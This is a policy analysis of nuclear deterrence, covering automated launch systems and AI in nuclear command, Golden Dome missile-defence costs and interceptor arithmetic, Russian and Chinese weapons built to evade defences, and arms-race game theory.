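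Better software doesn't necessarily make it safe to remove the officer. Suppose an old system gives a false alarm every 20 years and the officer catches nine out of ten, so one gets past him every 200 years. If new software makes false alarms ten times rarer but fires without human approval, it also launches by mistake every 200 years. Keeping the officer as well as the new software would reduce that to once every 2,000 years, provided he stayed alert. But people tend to trust a machine that is usually right (automation bias). If the officer caught only half of the remaining false alarms, one would get through every 400 years.

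Software can also give wrong answers because people feed it biased data. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mainly information that confirmed their fears. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

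An enemy could supply false data to hide an attack and prevent retaliation, or a third party could use it to fake an attack and start a war between two of its rivals. A government that launched ballistic missiles in response to false data could not call them back. By contrast, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010, but prices then recovered.

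### Automation as a threat

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate against a nuclear attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call it a fundamentally defensive system, but warn that a similar machine could help a state get away with aggression.

A threat to use nuclear weapons over a limited war is normally hard to believe, because the other side could retaliate and both would be ruined. If a leader hands the decision to a computer programmed to launch regardless, the enemy can no longer count on the leader to back down. In the usual comparison, two drivers race towards each other in a game of chicken and one throws away the steering wheel.

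A defensive system may need little more than a new trigger to become coercive. A machine that fires after nuclear explosions at home threatens only a nuclear attacker, but the same machine would protect an invasion if it were set to fire when foreign aircraft approached its owner's troops in the invaded country. Outsiders can't easily inspect the software to see which trigger it uses.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in Britain with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the main comparison, President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Putin decides whether to launch in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies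 have confirmed the order.

They ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). In the first public sample, each of 800 people read one of the two versions, assigned at random. The second public sample read softer wording that did not specify whether Putin or a computer had the final say. Because there were only 117 MPs, each read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

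| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would fire if NATO acted | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Support for NATO action | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | more than 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

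In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed NATO action, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported action.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance that Russia would fire at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet their support for NATO action was nine points lower against the automated threat. This doesn't fit the theory well, since automation was supposed to work by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The difference in support also amounts to only ten or eleven people.

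The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more frightening to the public. It is weaker evidence of how a government would behave, because the scenario removes any doubt that the leader has really given up control over the launch. That doubt would matter a great deal in practice, since a leader who claims to have given up control has every reason to secretly keep a way to override the system, and intelligence agencies might be unable to find out.

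### The US–China statement on human control

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he "wouldn't call it an agreement," although the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

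The statement is narrower than the American promise. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but doesn't stop AI from analysing warnings or recommending a response. Chris McGuire, another former official, tells ChinaTalk that AI will be needed throughout the command system, especially for early warning, as long as the president makes the final decision. But a president with six minutes to decide, one recommendation and no other source of information might have little real control over the decision.

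It is also unclear what would count as human control. Hoffman's version of Perimeter might qualify, because an officer launches the rockets. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that their automatic mode also qualifies, because a president would have chosen the response and switched it on, even if the choice came months before the launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have agreed on no definitions and no way to hold each other to account. Vaddi points out that checking the promise would require knowing how each country's armed forces use AI, which both countries keep secret.

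Little has happened since. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as was known, President Trump had not withdrawn from the understanding. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step and report that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon for now. Work on early warning continues, though. Agahi reports that a Pentagon technology office has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other data to identify threats. Russia, which has the best-known automated system, has not pledged to maintain human control, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

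### How much this helps against better AI

Against a rival with superior AI, launch on warning could save missiles that would otherwise be lost. In the opening example, a state with 300 warheads delivered nine because only a tenth of its arsenal survived. If it could fire half its arsenal before the attack landed, and nothing else changed, it would deliver 45. Perimeter would help less. With it, nine-tenths of the surviving weapons might receive orders instead of half, and the state would then deliver about 16.

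These gains depend on the rival attacking in the expected way. Launch on warning fails if the rival can blind the sensors or evade them with stealthy cruise missiles. Perimeter fails if the rival never sets off a nuclear explosion on the victim's territory. Ryabikhin notes that Russian officers already worry about precise conventional weapons destroying their nuclear forces. A state with much better AI might find the launchers and destroy them with such weapons, and Perimeter as Hoffman describes it would not respond.

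A broader trigger, such as conventional strikes on missile bases or a sudden loss of contact with several submarines, is the obvious remedy, but it would make the system much more likely to fire by mistake. Bad weather, faulty equipment or an ordinary war could produce the same signals.

The risk also depends on how long the system stays on. If a system that is always on has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, the risk over 30 years is about 3 per cent. Switching it on only during crises, for ten days a year, would reduce this to less than 0.1 per cent, or to about 0.8 per cent if accidents were ten times as likely in a crisis. A state that feared a surprise attack from a rival with better AI could not rely on having warning of a crisis, so it might leave the system on all the time.

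Missiles launched by such an accident would probably be aimed at the leading state, so it has a selfish reason to keep its rival calm. It could promise to leave the rival's leaders and command links alone, much as the United States did when it learned of Perimeter. But the rival would struggle to believe that promise if it kept finding intruders in its networks.

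## Golden Dome and the cost of missile defence

A missile launched in retaliation must get past the attacker's defences. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend the whole country against intercontinental missiles, and they have hit their targets in 55 per cent of tests. If 300 warheads arrived together, the interceptors would stop about 24. But in the opening example, only 15 warheads survived the first strike and received orders. With about three interceptors for each warhead, only one or two would get through on average. If five warheads arrived, the chance of stopping them all would be better than 99 per cent.

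Even a defence this small could therefore help a state that strikes first. These figures overstate how well the defence would work, because they leave out decoys and assume that wartime conditions would resemble those in tests. But they help explain why Russia and China worry about Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, which could add thousands of interceptors in orbit.

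### Three chances to hit a missile

A defender can try to stop a missile while its engines burn, while its warhead coasts through space, or while the warhead falls towards its target. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, examines how well each approach would work against one North Korean missile or a salvo of ten.

The boost phase, when the engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust is easy to see, and a hit stops the missile before it can release its warheads and decoys. But an interceptor has very little time to reach the missile, because sensors need about 45 seconds to work out where a solid-fuelled missile is going, and North Korea's Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. The study found no safe place at sea or in the air from which even a fast interceptor could reach it soon enough to protect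 Boston. Many Russian and Chinese silos are much further inland, so a boost-phase defence against them would have to be in orbit. An attacker can make interception harder by firing several missiles at once, adding decoy rockets, or making the missiles change direction in flight.

The 44 existing interceptors work in the midcourse phase, the 20 to 30 minutes when the warhead coasts through space. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys the warhead by steering into it. There may be time for a second attempt. But a balloon in space follows the same path as a warhead, because there is no air to slow it down. An attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside one. All these objects appear as points of light to the kill vehicle until the last few seconds.

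The attacker can also interfere with the radars that guide the interceptors. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a region of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows the balloons and exposes the warhead, but less than a minute remains to intercept it. Interceptors must therefore be close to whatever they protect. The US Army's THAAD system has a range of up to 200 kilometres against slower missiles. Even if each battery could protect everything within that range from an intercontinental warhead, covering the continental United States would take more than 60 batteries. An attacker could send several warheads at one battery, use warheads that manoeuvre, or target a city without a battery.

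Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* argues that this is no evidence that Golden Dome would work. Intercontinental warheads travel about seven times as fast as those rockets, and Iron Dome intercepts its targets inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't work. A city can also survive if one in ten conventional rockets gets through.

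### What 44 interceptors can do

The 55 per cent figure comes from 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999, as of early 2025. American crews would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each shot has an independent 55 per cent chance of success, the chance that four shots all miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, so the defence has about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. Forty-four interceptors are enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959¹¹, or about 63 per cent.

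Twenty tests are too few to establish the success rate with much confidence. Eleven hits are reasonably consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent, which would put the chance of stopping all 11 warheads between 7 and 97 per cent.

The tests were also easy. According to the American Physical Society, testers timed every successful intercept so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When they used decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance with which object to look for. The system has never been tested against several missiles at once.

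Realistic decoys would quickly use up the interceptors. The table's figures are for a defender that cannot tell decoys from warheads and divides its 44 shots equally among all the objects.

| Decoys per warhead | Objects to hit | Shots at each | Chance of stopping all 11 warheads | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 4 | 63% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 44 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |

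Firing four interceptors at each warhead doesn't help if they all fail for the same reason, such as a design fault. In the extreme case, either every interceptor works or none does. The defence then has a 55 per cent chance of stopping all 11 warheads, not much lower than before, and a 45 per cent chance of stopping none. An attacker would therefore have to be very confident that its interceptors work before starting a nuclear war.

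The US Navy could add many more interceptors. In 2020 one of its ships destroyed an intercontinental-range target with an SM-3 IIA, a missile designed for shorter-range threats. The test conditions were highly favourable, and the same decoys would work against the SM-3 IIA. But the Navy planned to have 60 ships able to carry such interceptors, and the physicists calculate that American interceptors would then far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. They think this gives China a reason to build more missiles.

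### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of range

An interceptor in low orbit can't stay over Russian or Chinese silos, because it circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it. In the American Physical Society study, an interceptor could reach a slow-burning missile from about 1,000 kilometres away, so it could cover about 3 million square kilometres. The interceptors in the study travel over a band of some 360 million square kilometres on either side of the equator, so on average fewer than one in 100 is close enough to a given launch site.

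The study estimates that 400 interceptors would guarantee that at least one was within reach of a single North Korean Hwasong-15, whose engines burn for almost five minutes. Three or four would be in range on average, but the defender has to plan for the moment when the fewest are in range.

Stopping a faster-burning missile requires many more interceptors. After working out the missile's course, the defender has about 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only about 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18. An interceptor also needs time to pick up speed, so it can travel only about half as far against the Hwasong-18. It therefore covers about a quarter of the area, and the defender needs about four times as many interceptors.

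| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum figures. They assume that interceptors never fail, and they leave Alaska and the northern cities of the United States undefended.

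The number of interceptors needed also depends on the timing of the launches. After about 200 seconds, new interceptors have moved into place over the launch site, so stopping ten Hwasong-18s fired more than 200 seconds apart would take only about 1,600 interceptors in orbit, plus a few to replace those used. Survivors of a first strike might well fire like this, because damaged command links would make it hard for crews to launch together. Experts call this "ragged retaliation", and War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* lists it among the smaller attacks that some of them want the United States to be able to stop.

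### Star Wars and Nitze's test

President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hoping to protect Americans from Soviet missiles. Critics called it Star Wars because many of the proposed weapons would be in space. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set two conditions for deploying a defence that worked. It had to be survivable, because an enemy that could easily destroy it would be tempted to strike first. It also had to be cheaper at the margin, so that adding defences cost less than adding missiles to overcome them, which means a cost-exchange ratio below 1.

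The early plans were vulnerable because they put several interceptors on each large satellite, so one anti-satellite weapon could destroy all the interceptors on a satellite. Brilliant Pebbles, a design from the late 1980s, partly solved this by proposing to put thousands of small interceptors into orbit separately, each able to find its own target. After the Cold War, President George H. W. Bush reduced the plan to about 1,000 interceptors for use against limited attacks, and the Clinton administration cancelled it in 1993. Pimpale (2026) attributes the cancellation to cost in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also removed much of the reason for building the system, and the ABM Treaty still prohibited space-based defences.

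Even small, separate interceptors may not be survivable enough. An attacker needs to destroy only the few interceptors about to come within range of its launch site. It could then fire through the gap before others arrived. But a state that has just suffered a first strike may have no working anti-satellite weapons left.

Present defences also fail Nitze's cost test. The 44 interceptors cost about $70 million each, so firing four at a warhead costs $280 million. The American Physical Society estimates that an extra intercontinental missile costs about $20 million, which gives a ratio of 14 before the attacker adds any decoys. The ratio is far worse for interceptors in orbit, about 1,000 according to the study, because each extra missile in a salvo requires hundreds more of them. The study's estimate of $100 billion to $180 billion for a defence against ten Hwasong-15s implies a ratio of 500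 to 900, which is still far too high to pass the test.

### Golden Dome's plans and price

Trump's order called for defences against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. He put the cost at $175 billion and said he expected the system to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

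The current plan is slower and initially much narrower. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants a first stage by 2028 to deter a limited attack by a state such as North Korea or a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. This stage would mostly connect and upgrade existing systems. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein estimates that the programme will cost $185 billion through 2035.

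The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress independent cost estimates, arrived at a much higher figure of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published a full design, so CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a hypothetical system that would roughly meet the requirements of Trump's order, with one layer of interceptors in space and three on the surface. The estimate is not directly comparable with Guetlein's, which covers a shorter period and perhaps a smaller system.

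Most of the money would go on the space layer. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* reports CBO's calculation that 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. Each interceptor would cost $22 million and stay up for about five years before atmospheric drag brought it down, so the United States would have to build some 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit. Over 20 years, the space layer would cost $743 billion, including operations. Without it, the system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One, but would no longer meet the terms of Trump's order. CBO says that even the full system could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

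Supporters argue that a partial defence is still worth having. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says that it can deter attacks and give leaders more time and options in a crisis. This is a good argument for defending American leaders and command posts. A president who expects to survive the first few missiles has less need to launch on warning, and protecting one state's ability to retaliate doesn't threaten another's. But many of the same interceptors could also protect American cities from whatever Russian or Chinese missiles survived an American first strike, and Russia and China can't tell from the hardware which use the United States intends.

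By early December 2026, it was unclear whether the space layer would go ahead. The US Space Force had signed prototype contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies and hoped to demonstrate an interceptor by 2028. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the competition after disappointing early results. Guetlein has told Congress that he won't put the space interceptors into production if they are unaffordable.

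Funding for the whole programme was also uncertain. Congress had provided about $23 billion by April. In November, Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, a Cato Institute article that opposes the programme. The administration had wanted much of the money to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill on its own. The committee said that relying on this threatened the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Democrats, who have questioned the cost, take control of Congress in January 2027.

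### What AI could make cheaper

AI might considerably reduce the cost of designing, testing and certifying interceptors. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. At two American launch companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

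Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would also require manufacturing and materials to become several times cheaper. The two launch companies may be a misleading guide because they produce in small numbers. A factory that builds 1,600 interceptors a year already spreads its design costs over many units, which leaves less for AI to save.

Cheaper launches would no longer reduce the cost much. According to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025), older studies assumed launch prices of about $10,000 a pound, which made launch at least 40 per cent of their estimates. CBO now assumes $500 a kilogram, about 45 times less, and launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of its total. Even free launches would save less than $40 billion of the $743 billion.

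Better AI cannot keep a low satellite above a missile silo. A higher orbit would avoid most of the drag but put the interceptor further from its target. Faster interceptors would reach further but need more fuel and weigh more. AI could save some time by recognising a launch sooner or by firing without waiting for a person. Removing a 30-second decision would cut the number of interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-18s from 36,000 to 16,000, but nobody would then have time to check whether the apparent attack was a satellite launch.

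The geometry weakens Pimpale's argument that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That would favour a defender that needed only a few interceptors per missile, as a ground-based system might if it could recognise decoys. But in CBO's system, the defender has to build about 3,000 interceptors over 20 years for each missile it wants to be able to engage. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $300 million.

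An AI lead becomes more dangerous when the leading state combines it with a first strike. Suppose a missile, its silo and 20 years of upkeep cost $200 million, a deliberately high guess. CBO's space layer costs about $74 billion for each missile in a salvo, or about 370 times as much. If AI cut the cost of the whole layer to a tenth, the ratio would fall to 37. If a first strike also destroyed nine missiles in ten, the victim would have to build ten for each one that survived to retaliate, and the ratio would fall to 3.7.

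That is still above 1, but a state with a much larger economy might accept it. In the earlier blog post, pimpale suggests AI could make about 100,000 orbiting interceptors affordable for a superpower. At a tenth of CBO's price, replacing a fifth of them each year would cost about $44 billion, or 4 per cent of the $1.1 trillion defence bill now before the Senate. Based on CBO's estimates, the 100,000 interceptors could engage about 130 missiles at once. That is too few to stop Russia's full force, but probably more than would survive a successful first strike.

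If the surviving crews fired at different times, the ratio could fall below 1, because the same constellation could intercept their missiles one after another. A state that fears this could invest in command links that let its surviving crews fire together, which might cost much less than building ten new missiles for each one it expects to keep.

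## Russian and Chinese weapons built to get past defences

A state that fears a missile shield can build more missiles or build weapons that the shield was not designed to stop. Russia already has far more warheads than American interceptors could handle, but is also developing an underwater drone called Poseidon and a cruise missile called Burevestnik, both nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed. China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019 and has tested a weapon that travels through orbit. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* acknowledges that the United States designed its present defences for limited, mostly ballistic attacks. Weapons like these could therefore avoid most of those defences.

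### Poseidon

In November 2015 Russian television showed a glimpse of a briefing slide about Status-6, a huge torpedo that Russia now calls Poseidon. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND report based on three expert workshops.

Geist and Lohn see Russia's underwater drone as a sign that Russian leaders doubt their ability to retaliate, because the United States can threaten their nuclear forces and is building missile defences. After an American first strike, a submarine in the Arctic would release the drone, which would cross the ocean and explode on the American coast. Signals travel poorly underwater, so the drone would have to avoid defences by itself. They say progress in AI had only recently made this possible.

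Poseidon is 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). Its claimed top speed is 185 kilometres an hour, though Geist and Lohn suggest it might cross the ocean at about 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a full-range voyage would take just over four days. The Czech article *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* (volny.centrum.cz) gives estimates of the warhead's yield from 2 to 100 megatons and notes that experts dispute whether it could cause a "radioactive tsunami".

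Testing of the Poseidon drone has been limited. Russia first tested a prototype in 2016. In October 2025 President Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the drone's reactor had run "for a certain period of time". The test he described doesn't show that the drone can cross an ocean or find its way past defences.

The Khabarovsk, the submarine meant to carry Poseidon, is also late. It can reportedly carry six. Work on it began in 2014 and the navy expected it in 2020, but it first went to sea in August 2026. At the end of November it still had to pass trials before the navy would accept it, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*.

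To stop a Poseidon, a defender would have to detect it and then get a weapon in front of it. Nobody outside Russia knows how easy it is to detect. It would probably be very loud at 100 kilometres an hour and might be quiet at 10, but at that speed the voyage would take six weeks.

Suppose that seabed sensors detect a fast Poseidon 100 kilometres offshore, and that helicopters must drop torpedoes on it before it comes within 50 kilometres of the coast. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the 50 kilometres between those points in 30 minutes. A helicopter that needs ten minutes to take off and flies at 250 kilometres an hour can travel 83 kilometres in the remaining 20 minutes. The United States would need a base about every 130 kilometres, or roughly 40 bases along the mainland's Atlantic and Pacific coasts. If the drone travelled at 185 kilometres an hour, the helicopters would arrive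 too late and the sensors would have to be further out.

This defence would be expensive to set up and keep on alert, but it would cost about the same against six drones as against thirty. It might be cheaper to follow the few submarines that carry Poseidon, or to destroy them in port at the start of a war. The drone could avoid this dependence on submarines by waiting at sea on its own. William Alberque, a former arms control official, thinks this is possible in theory, according to Gazzetta's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek article that draws on The Telegraph.

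Russia can defeat present American defences without its Poseidon drone. If only 5 per cent of its deployed warheads survived an attack and were launched, the United States would face about 90 warheads with 44 interceptors. Richard Connolly, a specialist on the Russian military, says Poseidon serves mainly for deterrence and propaganda, according to Newsbomb's *Tο «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» με τις πυρηνικές τορπίλες Poseidon της Ρωσίας*. That seems right for now, but the drone would also be useful insurance if the United States built much better defences.

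### Burevestnik

According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, Russia started work on Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, after the United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences. An ordinary cruise missile is limited in range by the fuel it carries. Burevestnik's reactor would let it take a very long route around radars and approach from an unexpected direction. It flies slower than sound and only 50 to 100 metres above the ground, according to 72news.ru's *Washington Examiner указал США на отсутствие аналогов ракете «Буревестник»*.

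Most early tests of Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile failed. *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*, an article on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, reports at least 13 tests by 2019 and says Western analysts considered two of them partly successful. An explosion linked to the programme killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company in August 2019, and two more people died later. *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) describes commercial radar satellite images that showed Russia preparing to test again on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya two years after the accident.

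In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, reported that a Burevestnik missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, an average of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, which is about the speed of an airliner. The Ukrainian Focus article *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"* reports that Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight.

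Putin then announced that the trials were complete, but in May 2026 he said the work was in its final stage. In August Russia sent both of its missile-tracking aircraft to Novaya Zemlya, a possible sign of another test, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). Burevestnik therefore seems close to deployment but not finished.

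A defender's main difficulty is seeing the missile over the horizon. A radar on a 30-metre mast can detect an object 50 metres up from about 50 kilometres away, which gives just over three minutes of warning. Because the missile can come from any side, the United States would need about 175 such radars to surround its mainland. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a range of about 420 kilometres, so 21 aircraft might be enough. Keeping that many in the air continuously would take a fleet of perhaps 80, and these figures include no overlap to cover breakdowns.

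Once a radar has found Burevestnik, a fighter could probably shoot it down with an ordinary air-to-air missile, which costs roughly $1 million. A cruise missile with a reactor almost certainly costs far more. Burevestnik would force the United States to spend heavily on surveillance, but after that, each extra missile would probably cost Russia more than it would cost the United States to shoot down.

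Large numbers of ordinary cruise missiles are a harder problem. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025) forecasts that Russia and China will each have 5,000 cruise missiles by 2035. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) cautions that the forecast is hard to assess because the agency didn't explain its assumptions. The agency also published the forecast to show what Golden Dome would have to stop.

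### China's orbital and hypersonic weapons

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had sent a hypersonic glide vehicle around the world that summer. A glide vehicle separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. This one reportedly missed its target by about 40 kilometres, too far to threaten a silo. China said the test was of a reusable spacecraft.

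A fractional orbital bombardment system is a weapon that enters orbit but comes down before completing a full circuit. The Soviet Union deployed one from 1969 to 1983. PISM reports an American forecast that China will have up to 60 of these weapons by 2035 and Russia up to 12.

The Japan Times says these weapons could reach the United States much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but that depends on the route. The route from China over the Arctic is about 11,000 kilometres and takes roughly 24 minutes at orbital speed, compared with about 30 for an ordinary missile. The route over Antarctica is about 29,000 kilometres and takes more than an hour.

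The southern route is useful because it avoids radars and interceptors that the United States placed to meet an attack from the north. An orbital weapon also stays low. Ground radar can detect an object at an altitude of 200 kilometres only when it is within about 1,600 kilometres, which gives three and a half minutes of warning. Infrared satellites would detect the launch much earlier, but it might look like an ordinary space launch. A defence would need sensors to track the weapon around the Earth and interceptors to cover the southern approaches.

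Hypersonic missiles with shorter ranges are further along. The Defense Intelligence Agency expects China's stock to grow from 600 to as many as 4,000 by 2035, according to The Washington Times (2025). Most of China's current missiles are meant for targets in Asia, not the American mainland. Glide vehicles spend much of their flight too low for interceptors that work in space, so a defender needs tracking satellites and short-range interceptors near each target.

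### How fast China's arsenal is growing

In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it kept building at the same pace. In its newest report, from December 2025, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Army Times (2025). It also said production had slowed. China had been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

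Independent estimates are similar. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600 warheads, with more in production. SIPRI puts it at 620 and estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. At that pace, China would have about 720 at the end of 2030 and 820 at the end of 2035. To reach 1,500 by the end of 2035, it would have to add almost 90 a year.

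President Trump said in November 2026 that China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. China would have to add about 300 warheads a year to match the whole American stockpile in that time, three times its fastest recent pace.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that China is expanding its nuclear force because its leaders worry that American strikes and missile defences would leave them unable to retaliate. China built its earlier force mainly against the Soviet Union, and stopped adding to it in the 1980s once it could hit Soviet cities. That force could do almost no damage to the United States, which China then regarded as nearly an ally. Chinese leaders began to worry after 2011, as they came to see the United States as their main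 adversary. Some American officials think instead that China wants parity with the United States or the ability to coerce its neighbours.

The table shows why a small nuclear power might react strongly to even a modest shield. As in the opening example, it assumes that 5 per cent of China's warheads survive an attack and receive orders. It also assumes that each of these flies on its own missile and that the defence stops ten, the number that the space layer in CBO's estimate could engage at once.

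| China's arsenal | Warheads fired in retaliation | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 290 (2019) | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| 620 (2026) | 31 | 21 |
| 1,000 (projected for 2030) | 50 | 40 |
| 1,500 (older projection for 2035) | 75 | 65 |

China's arsenal slightly more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, but in this example the number of warheads that get through rises almost fivefold.

Zhang expects the final size of the force to depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. His account fits the timing well, but it can't rule out the American worry, because a force large enough to survive an attack also gives its owner more freedom to threaten others.

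Fear of American AI may add to the pressure. *Страх в Китай*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, relays a New York Times review of more than 100 studies by Chinese researchers. Some of the researchers warn that AI could help the United States find and destroy China's missiles. Geist and Lohn point out that such a capability is destabilising if a rival believes in it, whether or not it works. China might therefore build more weapons even if American AI could not find its launchers.

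### Why both sides choose offence

A simple game shows how two states can end up with weapons that make both of them worse off. Each state either only protects its own forces, for example with shelters and spare command links, or also builds offensive weapons. A state that builds them loses 2 points for the expense and gains 4 for the leverage they give it over a rival without them, or for counterbalancing a rival that has them. A state loses 5 points if its rival has offensive weapons. In each cell, A's result comes first.

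| | B only protects its forces | B builds offensive weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **A only protects its forces** | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
| **A builds offensive weapons** | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B doesn't build, A gains 2 points by building and nothing by not building. If B builds, A loses 3 points by building and 5 by not building. A should therefore build in either case, and so should B. Both end up at −3. Each loses 2 points in money and 1 in safety, because its own weapons are worth 4 points but the other side's take away 5.

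The political scientist Robert Jervis described the wider problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, even if nobody wants a war. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Russia and China can't tell whether Golden Dome is meant to support a first strike. Russia says it began Burevestnik because the United States left the ABM Treaty, while Guetlein told senators that Golden Dome was a response to weapons "designed to evade or overwhelm our existing defenses". Each government can sincerely describe its own weapons as a reaction to the other's.

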